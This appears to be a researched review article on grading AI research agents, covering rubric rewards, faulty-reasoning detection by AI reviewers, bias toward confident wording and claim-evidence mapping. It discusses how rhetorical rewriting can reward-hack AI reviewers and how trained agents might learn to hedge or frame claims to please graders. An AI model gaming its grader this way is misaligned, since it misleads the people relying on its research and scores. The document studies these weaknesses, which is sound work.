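# Claim-evidence mapping and critique of interpretation in grading AI research

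## Why is the interpretation of research hard to grade?

An AI research agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search and the ability to run code, to answer a research question in writing. Some, which developers call deep research agents, read published work and write a report on it. Others propose hypotheses, run experiments and draft a scientific paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that the question is now whether anyone can check an agent's result, rather than whether the agent can finish the task.

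A grader is the person or model that scores a research output. Developers use its scores to compare agents and to train them by reinforcement learning, where the score becomes the agent's reward. In documentation for a service it is now withdrawing, OpenAI describes graders that return a number from 0 to 1, with partial credit possible. Its guide to training with them, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes a gradual process of sampling many answers and choosing the best ones. An agent therefore drifts towards whatever its grader scores highly. The guide also warns about lucky guesses, where a model reaches a right answer through incorrect reasoning and is still rewarded.

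A long report has no single right answer to compare it with, so graders usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trained a deep research agent in this way, every rubric item has a weight, and a second language model acting as judge gives the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, use a finer scale of 0 to 4, convert it to a score $s_r$ between 0 and 1 for each criterion $r$, and take the mean, weighted by the importance $w_r$ of each criterion:

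$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

This figure makes up half of the agent's reward. Correct formatting contributes 0.2, citation quality 0.2 and sufficient use of the search tools 0.1.

A rubric covers some parts of an output that are easy to check, such as whether code runs, whether a number matches the log, and whether a citation exists. Interpretation is the step from the results to what the writer takes them to show, including their cause, their scope and how certain they are. Framing is how the output presents its question, its importance and the reading of its results. Zhu and colleagues' criteria require a judge to treat facts and inferences differently. Each "factual" criterion comes with the documents that back it, but a "logical" criterion, about synthesis, comparison or reasoning, comes with none, so the judge model has to rely on its own reading.

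### The four layers of an empirical paper

A grader needs some account of a paper's parts to say where its interpretation goes wrong. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, divide an empirical paper into four layers. The method is the experimental set-up, and the results are what it produced. The conclusions are what the writers draw from the results, and the finding sums up the conclusions as a contribution to knowledge. The layers are connected by the support relation, in which evidence justifies a claim.

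Under their rule, a finding is sound if and only if every conclusion beneath it is sound and the conclusions jointly support it. Likewise, a conclusion is sound if and only if every result beneath it is sound and the results jointly support it. A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. A single failure at any level makes the finding above it unsound, however good the rest of the paper is. Overclaiming, or stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the evidence allows, is a common failure of this kind. Every number can be right while the finding still depends on a further conclusion that nobody established.

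Dycke and Gurevych distinguish soundness from convincingness. A paper can persuade readers through its authors' reputation or an appeal to emotion, but neither makes an unsupported claim sound. They also argue that judging a method takes background knowledge, whereas judging findings and conclusions depends mostly on the paper itself. If this is right, a language model that can read the whole paper should be well placed to judge its conclusions, but in their own experiment faulty logic had no significant effect on machine-written reviews. Under their definition, a claim is either supported or unsupported, but the grader still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

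### A constructed example: the memory module

Suppose a research agent is trying to improve another AI agent. It adds a memory module, which stores notes from earlier steps and feeds them back to the model later. The score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, rises from 61.0 to 64.0, and the research agent writes a paper concluding that the module improves planning. The code runs, both scores match the logs, and the citations are correct.

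The method here is to run the benchmark with and without the module, and the result is a rise of 3.0 points. The conclusion is that remembering earlier steps caused the rise, and the finding is that the module improves planning. But a memory module also makes the model process more text, and extra computation can raise a score by itself. Nobody ran the original agent with the same extra computation, so the result is consistent with either explanation. A strict reader could count the missing run as a flaw in the method, but the result is still true as stated, while the conclusion needs that run to support it. The finding also goes beyond the evidence, because an overall score does not separate planning from other abilities, such as recalling a fact.

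When an added module improves an agent's results, the gain may come from extra computation. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared web-browsing agents that had memory or skill modules with a plain agent on a similar budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes. When the plain agent was allowed up to 25 steps, it had a higher success rate than the best agent with a module and still used fewer tokens. Other memory modules appear to help in ways that extra computation doesn't explain. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent with working memory succeeded on 82.02% of a set of retail tasks, against 58.11% for the bare agent, though it used about 84,000 tokens per task against 67,000. Another way of controlling the memory used about 96,000 tokens per task but succeeded on only 65.57%,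 so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

So a grader who has only the constructed paper cannot know whether the module helps planning, only that the paper's evidence does not settle it. Even setting up the missing run would take some judgement. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with several working in sequence, on equal token budgets, and which did better depended on the budget. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on one question set, the sequence led at 100 tokens (46.2% accuracy against 33.3%) and the single agent led at 1,000 (55.1% against 50.7%). The researchers matched the budgets they requested because they could not reliably count the tokens each system used.

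### Nine out of ten for an unsupported finding

A rubric might have ten one-point items, nine on checkable parts of a paper and one on whether the conclusion follows from the results. A grader who makes no mistakes would give the memory paper 9 out of 10, even though its only finding is unsupported. A rival paper that ran the missing comparison and drew the right conclusion, but got one citation wrong, would get the same score. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, the faulty conclusion lowers the reward from 1.00 to 0.95 if the paper gets full marks for format, citations and search.

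A rubric adds up merits, but Dycke and Gurevych's rule requires every link to hold. A developer could give the interpretation item more weight. If it counted as much as the other nine together, the memory paper would drop to 5 out of 10, but the grader's mistakes would also count for more on the item it has the least information to judge. A low weight does not always matter in training. Zhu and colleagues' method judges each report relative to others on the same question, so if all of them pass the nine easy items, only the tenth separates them. The weight matters while reports still differ on the easy items, but raising it does not help at any stage if the grader cannot tell a good conclusion from a bad one.

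The nine-to-one ratio is invented, but real rubrics do lean towards items a grader can settle quickly. The general rubric in *Dr. Bench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, awards two points for an introduction, body and conclusion, one for headings and one for clean grammar. Another item covers whether the report demonstrates "logical reasoning such as cause-effect or comparison". The memory paper would probably pass that item because it reasons from cause to effect, though it does so badly. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) requires rubric items to have objective criteria that can be explicitly verified. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark with 4,014 rubric items, the link between evidence and conclusions falls under one of seven dimensions, and under its guidelines, rubric writers should prefer objective items. *CompareDR* (2026) instead has graders compare two reports side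 by side for most questions of reasoning and synthesis. The reasoning, synthesis and readability dimensions account for 285 of its 323 comparison criteria.

Concrete grading items leave less room for a judge model's biases and give more consistent scores, according to *DR Tulu*. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues more generally that how easy it is to train an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. "The score was 64.0" does well on the first four. "The module improves planning" fails at least the first two, because experts could disagree about it and settling it takes new experiments. Wei notes that some scientific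 hypotheses are harder to verify than to come up with, but that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On these tasks, a person's approval does not show that the work is correct, and training on approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. This is an argument about AI safety research rather than an experimental result, but this step of the argument does not depend on the subject of the research.

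### Two papers that their expert graders rejected

AI agents have already produced papers with competent engineering and poor conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for computing hardware. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering, from the literature review to hundreds of experiments, but both of their papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

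The paper with the lower score was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to use the model's inner workings to build an alarm for when such a model loses accuracy on new data. It tried a few internal signals, found that none gave an advantage, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and a kind of proof by example, though he added that in his own experience those signals do not work. The results were therefore credible, but they did not support the conclusion. He also found little that was new, since the alarm the agent recommended instead closely followed existing methods.

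The other question was whether one can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In his review, David Africa objected that the traits looked hand-picked and that the main measure might be circular, because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. He also could not see the point of the approach, since by the paper's own account it did no better than an existing technique once the two had equal capacity. Both reviewers complained about the writing. Interpretation was therefore one of several reasons for the rejections, although the summary of the reviews does list conclusions that "did not follow from the evidence".

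Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the tests went against them, so deceit does not explain the faults in their papers. AI reviewers that the agents consulted during the work raised many of the faults that experts later raised, but mixed them in with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Whether those AI reviewers could recognise good work is unknown, because they had only bad papers to judge.

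Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and also had their own preferred answers to the questions. But a rerun of the TabPFN task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Each review took days of work by an expert on that exact question, which makes it hard to grade all AI research this way. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained their agent on 8,864 tasks, with a group of reports for each. Ordinary peer review takes less work but is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees read the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

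### Three countermeasures and three tests

Researchers have proposed less demanding ways to direct a grader's attention to the conclusions. Claim-evidence mapping links each claim to the passages, data, code or experiments that its author offers in support, so that a grader can inspect each link. A separate critic is a model, other than the author or grader, that looks for faults in the conclusions. Adversarial testing of alternative explanations involves looking for other explanations that fit the results and checking whether the evidence rules them out, with a new experiment if necessary.

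Detection, the most basic of the three tests, checks whether the method finds the faulty interpretation. For the memory paper, the method should flag the missing comparison with a plain agent that uses as much compute. It should not flag a version of the paper that includes the comparison, because a method that flags every paper can't distinguish faulty interpretations from sound ones.

The next test is whether a correct objection lowers the grade. A grader can receive one and still award 9 out of 10 if the rubric has nowhere to count it or the grader treats it as one small complaint among many. To pass, the procedure must lower the faulty paper's score, and by more than it lowers a sound paper's.

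The last test is whether training on the changed grade improves the agent's conclusions. Rubric rewards can improve work that takes judgement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model was trained to write research plans with a frozen copy of itself as grader, and human experts preferred its plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. But a research plan has no results to interpret. An agent trained on graded conclusions might learn to run the missing comparison before claiming that memory helps planning, or it might learn only to hedge the same claim in ways that satisfy its grader. Finding out which it learned requires a judge who played no part in the training.

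## Do graders in fact neglect framing and interpretation?

Directing a grader towards the conclusions is only worthwhile if graders would otherwise overlook faults there. Much of the evidence comes from AI reviewers, which are language models that read a research paper and write a conference-style review, usually with a score. Some researchers have damaged a paper's reasoning to see whether its reviews become less favourable. Others have kept the results and changed only the wording to see whether the reviews change. A good grader would respond to the damaged reasoning and ignore the wording, but the AI reviewers in these experiments came closer to doing the reverse. The newest models' written comments do include criticism of conclusions, but it is unclear how much this criticism affects their scores.

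### Papers with a broken link

Dycke and Gurevych started with papers that major conferences on AI and language technology had accepted, so that the original reasoning would mostly be sound. Their final test set had 133 papers with empirical findings. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, listed the findings, conclusions and results in each paper and recorded which supported which. It then broke one of these links of support and adjusted the text to match. This produced up to three faulty versions of each paper, one for each kind of edit.

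| Layer edited | What the edit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turns a correlation into a cause, reverses a cause, or drops a condition | A speech model that beat two groups of rivals now "outperforms all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Adds a result that no experiment produced | A 5% gain on a mathematics benchmark now comes with "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
| Result | Weakens or negates a result but keeps the conclusion | A consistency score for ChatGPT falls from 0.907 to 0.807 |

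In the memory paper, an edit to the finding might turn "agents with the module scored higher" into "the module caused the higher score".

There were 391 faulty versions. Because a review can also change for reasons unrelated to logic, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 neutral versions as a control. These switched sentences between active and passive, swapped American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. The neutral edits changed slightly more text on average than the faulty ones, so the amount of editing alone could not explain a stronger reaction to the faulty versions.

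The researchers compared each review with the same system's review of the original paper and measured the average change in how many aspects of the research logic the review discussed, what share of its statements were positive, and the overall score. If a reviewer notices faulty logic, the first should rise and the other two should fall, and all three should change more than they do after a neutral edit. The researchers did not check whether a review mentioned the planted error, because a reviewer might notice it and still have more serious complaints, such as a lack of novelty.

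They tested twelve reviewing systems. Five were general language models given a simple request for a review (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models), and another four were models from this group given the conference's reviewing guidelines. TreeReviewer divides the work among several model agents. The other two, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, use models further trained on peer reviews.

### No significant effect on the reviews

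None of the twelve systems reacted significantly more to faulty logic than to neutral edits on any of the three measures. DeepSeek-14B and Phi-4 came close with the simple prompt, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.035 for the share of positive statements. Both are below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but testing twelve systems can produce a few low values by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, the values rose to 0.068 and 0.153.

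To compare the systems, Dycke and Gurevych expressed each effect as a multiple of the ordinary variation in reviews:

$$z = \frac{|\text{ATE}_{\text{faulty}} - \text{ATE}_{\text{neutral}}|}{\sigma_{\text{neutral}}}$$

ATE, the average treatment effect, is the mean change from the review of the original paper, and $\sigma_{\text{neutral}}$ is the standard deviation of the changes after neutral edits. Averaged over the three measures, $z$ ranged from 0.018 for one version of DeepSeek-V3 to 0.126 for Reviewer2, so even the largest effect was about an eighth of the variation that neutral edits produced. Larger models did not do clearly better. Adding the conference's guidelines lowered $z$ for three of the four models tested with and without them, but all these values are too small to support strong conclusions.

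A null result could also mean that the measures are too insensitive, so the researchers built an artificial reviewer that always notices the planted error. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, added a comment about the error and lowered the score. Its $z$ was 1.702, and the effect was significant on all three measures.

This check shows that the experiment can detect a reviewer who catches every fault. It is weaker evidence that the experiment can detect one who catches only a few, because the artificial reviewer's output varied very little. After a neutral edit, 96% of its statements still matched those in its original review. For the real systems that the researchers compared in this way, the overlap was only 27% to 57%, so a change of spelling or layout could come with a substantially different set of complaints. The two systems with the lowest overlap also choose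 their words partly at random, which would explain some of this. So much variation could hide a weak reaction to faulty logic but not reliable detection, and a grader that catches a broken conclusion only occasionally is not much use as a source of reward.

Some of the planted faults are also debatable. Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 of the edited versions and judged that 90.2% of the edits made the paper unsound. But they agreed on this only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a score of 0.20 where 1 is full agreement. They disagreed, for example, about whether inserting the word "significant" amounts to a statistical claim. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a system that fails in this controlled setting will also fail on real papers. This seems too strong, since a reviewer could overlook an inflated phrase but still notice an unsupported central conclusion.

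Zhang and Abernethy had earlier found that GPT-4o-mini discovers around 40% of errors in papers. Dycke and Gurevych attribute the difference to the kind of error. Language models can spot a mistake in a standard formula mostly from memory, but they can catch the edits Dycke and Gurevych made only by comparing one part of the paper with another. The two studies also measured success differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. The systems are also old by now. The researchers ran them in mid-2025, and most used models that were small even then.

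### What newer models criticise

Recent models read papers far more closely, and they criticize different parts of them than human reviewers do. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked four of these models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) for conference-style reviews of 800 recent papers. Every paper had an appendix of at least 15 pages, supplementary material after the references that reviewers often treat as optional. Each model then named the one or two sections that each criticism in its own reviews came from.

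Almost all the models drew about half or more of their criticisms from material related to the appendix. The average was 62% for submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, compared with 8.4% in a sample of 800 human-written reviews from the conference's 2021 to 2024 editions. The pattern appears to be recent, since less than 30% of the criticisms from the older GPT-5 involved the appendix. It also does not depend on how the model receives the paper. GPT-6 Astra exceeded 50% when given papers through a chat window, a coding tool and two versions of its programming interface.

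These figures may overstate how distracted the models are, because a criticism counts as appendix-related if any of its evidence comes from the appendix. Criticisms of the appendix alone made up 14.2% of the total for models and 4.4% for humans. Nearly half of the models' criticisms therefore connected something in the appendix with something in the main text. Some of these are pedantic, such as a complaint that an equation and the appendix describe the weight on one term differently. But a careful grader would also compare a claim in the main text with the details of the experiment behind it, to test whether the experiment supports the claim.

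Ghosh and colleagues read through examples and found models questioning whether the results supported the claims and suggesting confounds, which are other factors that could have produced the same effect. One AI review objected that a study had not separated the effect of figurative language from that of "pragmatic intensity". The memory paper needs this kind of objection. Among the appendix-related criticisms, 39% of the models' points concerned results or analysis, compared with 20% of the humans' points. Human reviewers were much more likely to complain about presentation, such as essential explanations being moved out of the main text.

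The researchers consider many of the models' points valid but think the models rarely engage with a paper's core idea. In their own count of appendix-related criticisms, however, the share about the core idea was similar for models (1.4%) and humans (1.7%). The more serious problem may be proportion. If a review lists a missing control beside a dozen requests for confidence intervals, its reader has to work out which one undermines the conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues saw this happen with the AI reviewers their research agents consulted.

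Ghosh and colleagues did not measure whether each criticism was correct or how the criticisms related to the scores. The human and AI reviews cover different papers from different years, and the only requirement for the human sample was a 10-page appendix. A language model classified each criticism, though the researchers checked a sample by hand.

More recent human reviews would not necessarily make a better comparison. In human-written reviews, the share of criticisms related to the appendix rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026, after the newest models came out. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers are copying points from AI tools, but note that the timing alone does not prove it. If they are right, current peer reviews no longer show only what people notice by themselves.

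### Accepting the paper's own framing

Human reviewers and models differ most in how they treat the opening pages, where writers explain what problem they are addressing and why it matters. Human reviewers directed more of their criticisms at the first five pages and often disputed this framing, while the models almost never criticised the opening pages. The models concentrated on pages 6 and 7, which mostly contain results and analysis, and on the appendix, where they still found faults beyond page 30.

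For this comparison, Ghosh and colleagues used only the 159 of 800 human reviews that had at least one criticism of the appendix. This probably does not explain the gap, because it should shift the human criticisms towards the back of the paper. But a page number is a rough guide to what a criticism is about, since an objection to how the writers interpret their results will often point to the results. The pattern is better evidence that models don't challenge a paper's question or importance than that they ignore its conclusions.

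Two tests in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) give an idea of how this can happen, though they are too small to carry much weight. In the first, the researchers asked a system based on GPT-4o, an older model, whether a paper had a strong research background and addressed an important question. The answer was essentially the same whether the system had the abstract, the abstract and introduction, or the whole paper, and it came mostly from the abstract. The system was repeating the writers' own case for their work. In the second test, the researchers added sentences of unsupported praise to a paper's abstract and conclusion, and its average score over five runs rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100.

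### The same results in more confident wording

In a much larger experiment, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (*Style Over Substance?*, 2026) tested whether graders respond to how certain a paper sounds. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each. Claude was instructed to keep every result and the scope of every claim. Hedges such as "may" or "suggests" appeared 13.6 times per thousand words in the cautious versions and 0.8 times in the confident ones. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately.

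All six graders favoured the confident versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest preference, scoring the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the cautious version higher for 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest, at 40% and 6%, with the rest tied. At the researchers' acceptance threshold, it would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version. But the scores for about 85% of the pairs differed by no more than one point out of ten.

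The reviewers also gave separate scores for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. Confident wording raised the first three for all six reviewers. The instructions defined the evidence score as whether the experiments convincingly support the claims, so it directly measures how graders judge that support. If anything, confident wording should have lowered this score. A cautious claim needs less evidence than a confident one, so the same experiments should support it at least as well.

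Some of the marks that reviewers took off the cautious versions may be a reasonable response to papers that seem unsure of what their writers did. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedges as the original papers, and some of these hedges qualified the method rather than the conclusions. In one example, "we therefore evaluate" became "we therefore attempt to assess", which could make a reader wonder whether the evaluation succeeded. The cautious versions also scored lower than the confident ones on an automatic check of factual consistency (0.895 against 0.965), and removing the hedges made up only part of the difference.

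Comparisons with the original papers suggest that the reviewers were mainly penalising caution. All six scored the cautious versions below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them significantly below. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added only hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three models they tested. Adding words of certainty to the cautious versions also lowered scores. Penalising hedges is a flaw in a grader of research, because writers often need them to limit a conclusion correctly.

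Reviewers did not respond to every change of style. The researchers also rewrote the papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers, and this had no significant effect on the overall score for any of the six.

### How human reviewers compare

Dycke and Gurevych did not ask human reviewers to review their faulty versions, so we don't know how many of the same faults people would catch. The three researchers who checked the edits could see where each one was, so we can't tell from their answers how many they would have found unaided. They agreed only weakly, which suggests that people would also struggle to grade the subtler cases consistently.

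Wording can affect human reviewers too. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite two studies on this. In an experiment, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same scientific content lower when the abstract is in less native-like English. The other study found a modest association between writing style and reviewers' recommendations in a simulated peer review. Neither study tested whether reviewers notice unsupported conclusions, so they do not show whether people grade interpretation better or worse than models do.

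Checking agreement with human scores is a common way to validate an AI grader, but a grader can do well on this measure and still favor confident wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared AI scores for the original papers with the average of several human reviewers' scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, compared with 0.835 for a human reviewer measured against the others, yet it had the strongest preference for confident wording of any model tested. An average of several people's scores tends to avoid extremes, so a model that also avoids them can closely match the average without having followed the argument of any particular paper.

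### Asking for a stricter review

An obvious remedy is to tell the grader to look for evidence and disregard presentation. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly from very low to very high human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper in opposite directions along six dimensions of style. For example, one version claimed novelty more assertively and its counterpart more cautiously. Five AI reviewers scored every version under a standard prompt and a strict one. The strict prompt required concrete evidence for a high rating and prohibited rewarding presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

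The strict prompt lowered the overall score by 1.36 points on average, but it did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. The table gives the average gap in overall score between the two opposite versions of a paper, calculated from the researchers' averages. A score of 6 or more counted as at least a weak acceptance.

| What the rewriting changed | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, strict prompt |
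|---|---|---|
| How assertively the paper presents its claims as new | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| How much it emphasises favourable comparisons in the results | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| How broadly it frames its scope | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| How prominently it lists its contributions | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| How formal and technical it sounds | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| How complex its vocabulary and sentences are | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The three dimensions with large gaps all concern interpretation or framing, while complex vocabulary made almost no difference. Emphasis on the evidence changed the share of papers that received at least a weak acceptance by 13 percentage points on average. For novelty and evidence, the gaps were also larger in the reviewers' scores for contribution and soundness than in their score for presentation. The reviewers therefore seem to have treated assertive framing as a sign of better science, rather than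 simply rewarding good writing.

The gaps for novelty and evidence were wider on average under the strict prompt, but this varied with the rewriting and reviewing models, so it does not show that strictness makes the problem worse. Individual scores are also noisy. Low first scores tended to rise after any rewriting and high ones tended to fall, as expected if the first score was partly luck. Comparing two opposite versions of the same paper largely avoids this problem.

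A weakness that matters more for judging interpretation is that the rewriting models could change captions, tables and the discussion of results, and their instructions did not require each sentence to keep the same meaning. Automatic checks covered items such as citations, equations and code, but the rewriting models themselves had to keep the findings and the limits of the evidence intact. A version with a narrower scope may claim less, so a reviewer could fairly give it a lower score for contribution. A lower score for soundness would be harder to justify on those grounds.

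The strict prompt would at least make high scores rarer for someone comparing research agents, but it would help less with training. When reports are scored relative to each other, as in Zhu and colleagues' method, a penalty that falls equally on every report cancels out. The agent still learns from the score differences that come from framing.

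## How does claim-evidence mapping work?

A strict prompt instructs a grader to demand evidence, but the grader still has to find it. A claim-evidence map attaches the evidence to each claim in advance. Researchers have built such maps for cited reports, experimental papers and the working files of AI research agents. The designs differ, but most follow the same five steps: extract the claims, classify them, attach evidence, judge whether each piece of evidence supports its claim, and combine the judgements.

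### The five steps

Extraction turns prose into separate statements that can each be true or false. It also requires deciding what counts as a claim. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, had a language model extract only the core claims that a research agent presented as established. The model merged repeated claims and left out hypotheses, plans and withdrawn claims. These exclusions are fair to the agent, which should not lose marks for a hypothesis it never asserted. But if the model misses a conclusion, no later step will check it.

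A claim's type determines what kind of evidence it needs and sometimes whether it is checked. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, sorts claims into six types, A to F. A type A claim has its own citation. Types B and C do not. Type B relies on a source cited earlier in the same paragraph, and type C relies on one cited in a previous paragraph. Types D to F cover statements about the report's structure, internal statements and others that the checker cannot verify. *DEER* compares only types A to C with outside sources. The table paraphrases an example from the benchmark.

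| Sentence in the report | Type | Source to check |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-junction solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories (with a citation) | A | The cited source |
| Layering different semiconductors caused this increase | B | The source cited in the previous sentence |
| The higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need | C | The source cited in the previous paragraph |
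| The new panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane | F | None |

To attach evidence to the uncited claims, a language model looks for the earlier sentences that each one depends on. If $C(s_i)$ is the set of citations in sentence $s_i$, and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the checker consults every source in

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

Han and colleagues argue that a wrongly inherited citation does little harm, because the checker still has to find that the source supports the claim.

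Two sentences in the example are interpretations. One names a cause, and the other predicts a consequence for land use. If the cited source reports only the cells' efficiency, a strict checker will mark both as unsupported, even though the prediction might be a reasonable inference. The benchmark grades reasoning separately, through a rubric that includes analytical soundness. Experts also wrote guidance for each task on what a good report should cover. Adding this guidance raised the average correlation between the judge models' scores and human scores from 0.64 to 0.73, so the models apparently applied experts' criteria less reliably without it.

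To judge a support relation, a grader labels the link between the claim and the evidence. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) uses four labels: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, is missing, or is mixed. The system sends every claim with one of the last three labels back to its author. Separating contradicted claims from those with missing evidence is useful because an author would normally withdraw the former but might be able to support the latter with another experiment.

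The last step combines the labels, often by calculating the share of claims that are supported. As with the ten-item rubric, many easy claims can then outweigh one unsupported conclusion.

### The memory paper as a map

The constructed paper about the memory module makes at least five claims.

| Claim | Evidence attached | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The plain agent scored 61.0 | Log of the first run | Supported |
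| The agent with the module scored 64.0 | Log of the second run | Supported |
| The score rose by 3.0 points | Both logs | Supported |
| Remembering earlier steps caused the rise | Both logs | Missing: no run of the plain agent with the same extra computation |
| The module improves planning | Overall benchmark score | Missing: no measure that separates planning from other abilities |

Three of the five claims, or 60%, have support. If the paper also makes 20 accurate statements about earlier work and its own set-up, the share rises to 23 of 25, or 92%, although the conclusions are no better supported. A grader therefore learns more from a list of the unsupported claims than from the percentage.

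The table is useful only because someone asked what evidence the causal claim would require. A less careful map would just list the two logs beside that claim. Every check of the evidence itself would still pass, because the logs exist, the numbers match them, and both logs are relevant to the claim.

### The step that a citation leaves out

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated the data behind a claim from the warrant, the general rule for moving from the data to the claim. In his example, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. People seldom state their warrants, and a warrant can have exceptions. Toulmin called the support for a warrant its backing, which here would be the nationality laws.

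In the memory paper, the data are the two scores and the claim is that remembering caused the difference. The warrant would be something like "if two runs differ only in whether the agent remembers earlier steps, any difference in score comes from remembering." That rule is reasonable, but it does not apply here because the agent with the module also processed more text. A link from the claim to the logs records the data but not the warrant.

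The philosopher John Pollock distinguished between two ways of defeating an argument. A rebutting objection is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting objection is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, if a wall looks red, learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts the inference that the wall is red, though it may still be red.

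Engineers use this distinction in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system, such as an aircraft, is safe enough to operate. In eliminative argumentation, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, they list possible objections to a claim, to its evidence and to the inference between them, then try to eliminate each one. For the memory paper, "extra computation alone could have raised the score" is an objection to the inference. The researchers can answer it by running the missing comparison, or limit their claim to the rise in the score.

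### Requiring the right kind of evidence

Some maps include part of the warrant. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the narrative paper with a package of files that an AI agent can read and run. Every claim in the package has a statement, a status, a list of results that would falsify it, and a pointer to the experiments that test it. The experiments point to the raw outputs. An automatic check confirms that all the fields are present and that the pointers lead to items that exist.

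A model called the Rigor Auditor then scores the argument from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. One is whether the experiments address what the claim asserts, and the standard depends on the kind of claim. A claim of improvement needs a comparison with a baseline, a general claim needs varied test conditions, and a causal claim needs an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what changes. These requirements serve as ready-made warrants, so the memory paper's simple comparison of scores would not pass unquestioned as proof of a cause.

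However, the memory paper already has a run without the module, and an auditor could count this as the required ablation. The run isolates the effect of the whole module, but it can't separate the effect of remembering from that of processing more text, because removing the module removes both. The auditor still has to ask which other explanations the ablation rules out, since a rule about the kind of experiment can't determine that.

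The list of falsifying results might help. A researcher filling it in could write that the causal claim fails if the plain agent also reaches 64.0 when given equal computation, and would then notice that nobody had run this test. But the researcher could also write a weaker criterion, that the claim fails if the module does not raise the score, which the existing results already rule out. The Rigor Auditor checks whether the criteria are testable and match the scope of the claim, so it might catch the weaker one.

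Liu and colleagues report that their format raised agents' accuracy on questions about research from 72.4% to 93.7%, and their success in reproducing it from 57.4% to 64.4%. These figures show that agents can find and repeat more of the work, but they don't measure whether the auditor detects unsupported conclusions. Reproducing the memory paper's results would not expose its fault either, since a second run would probably show the same rise.

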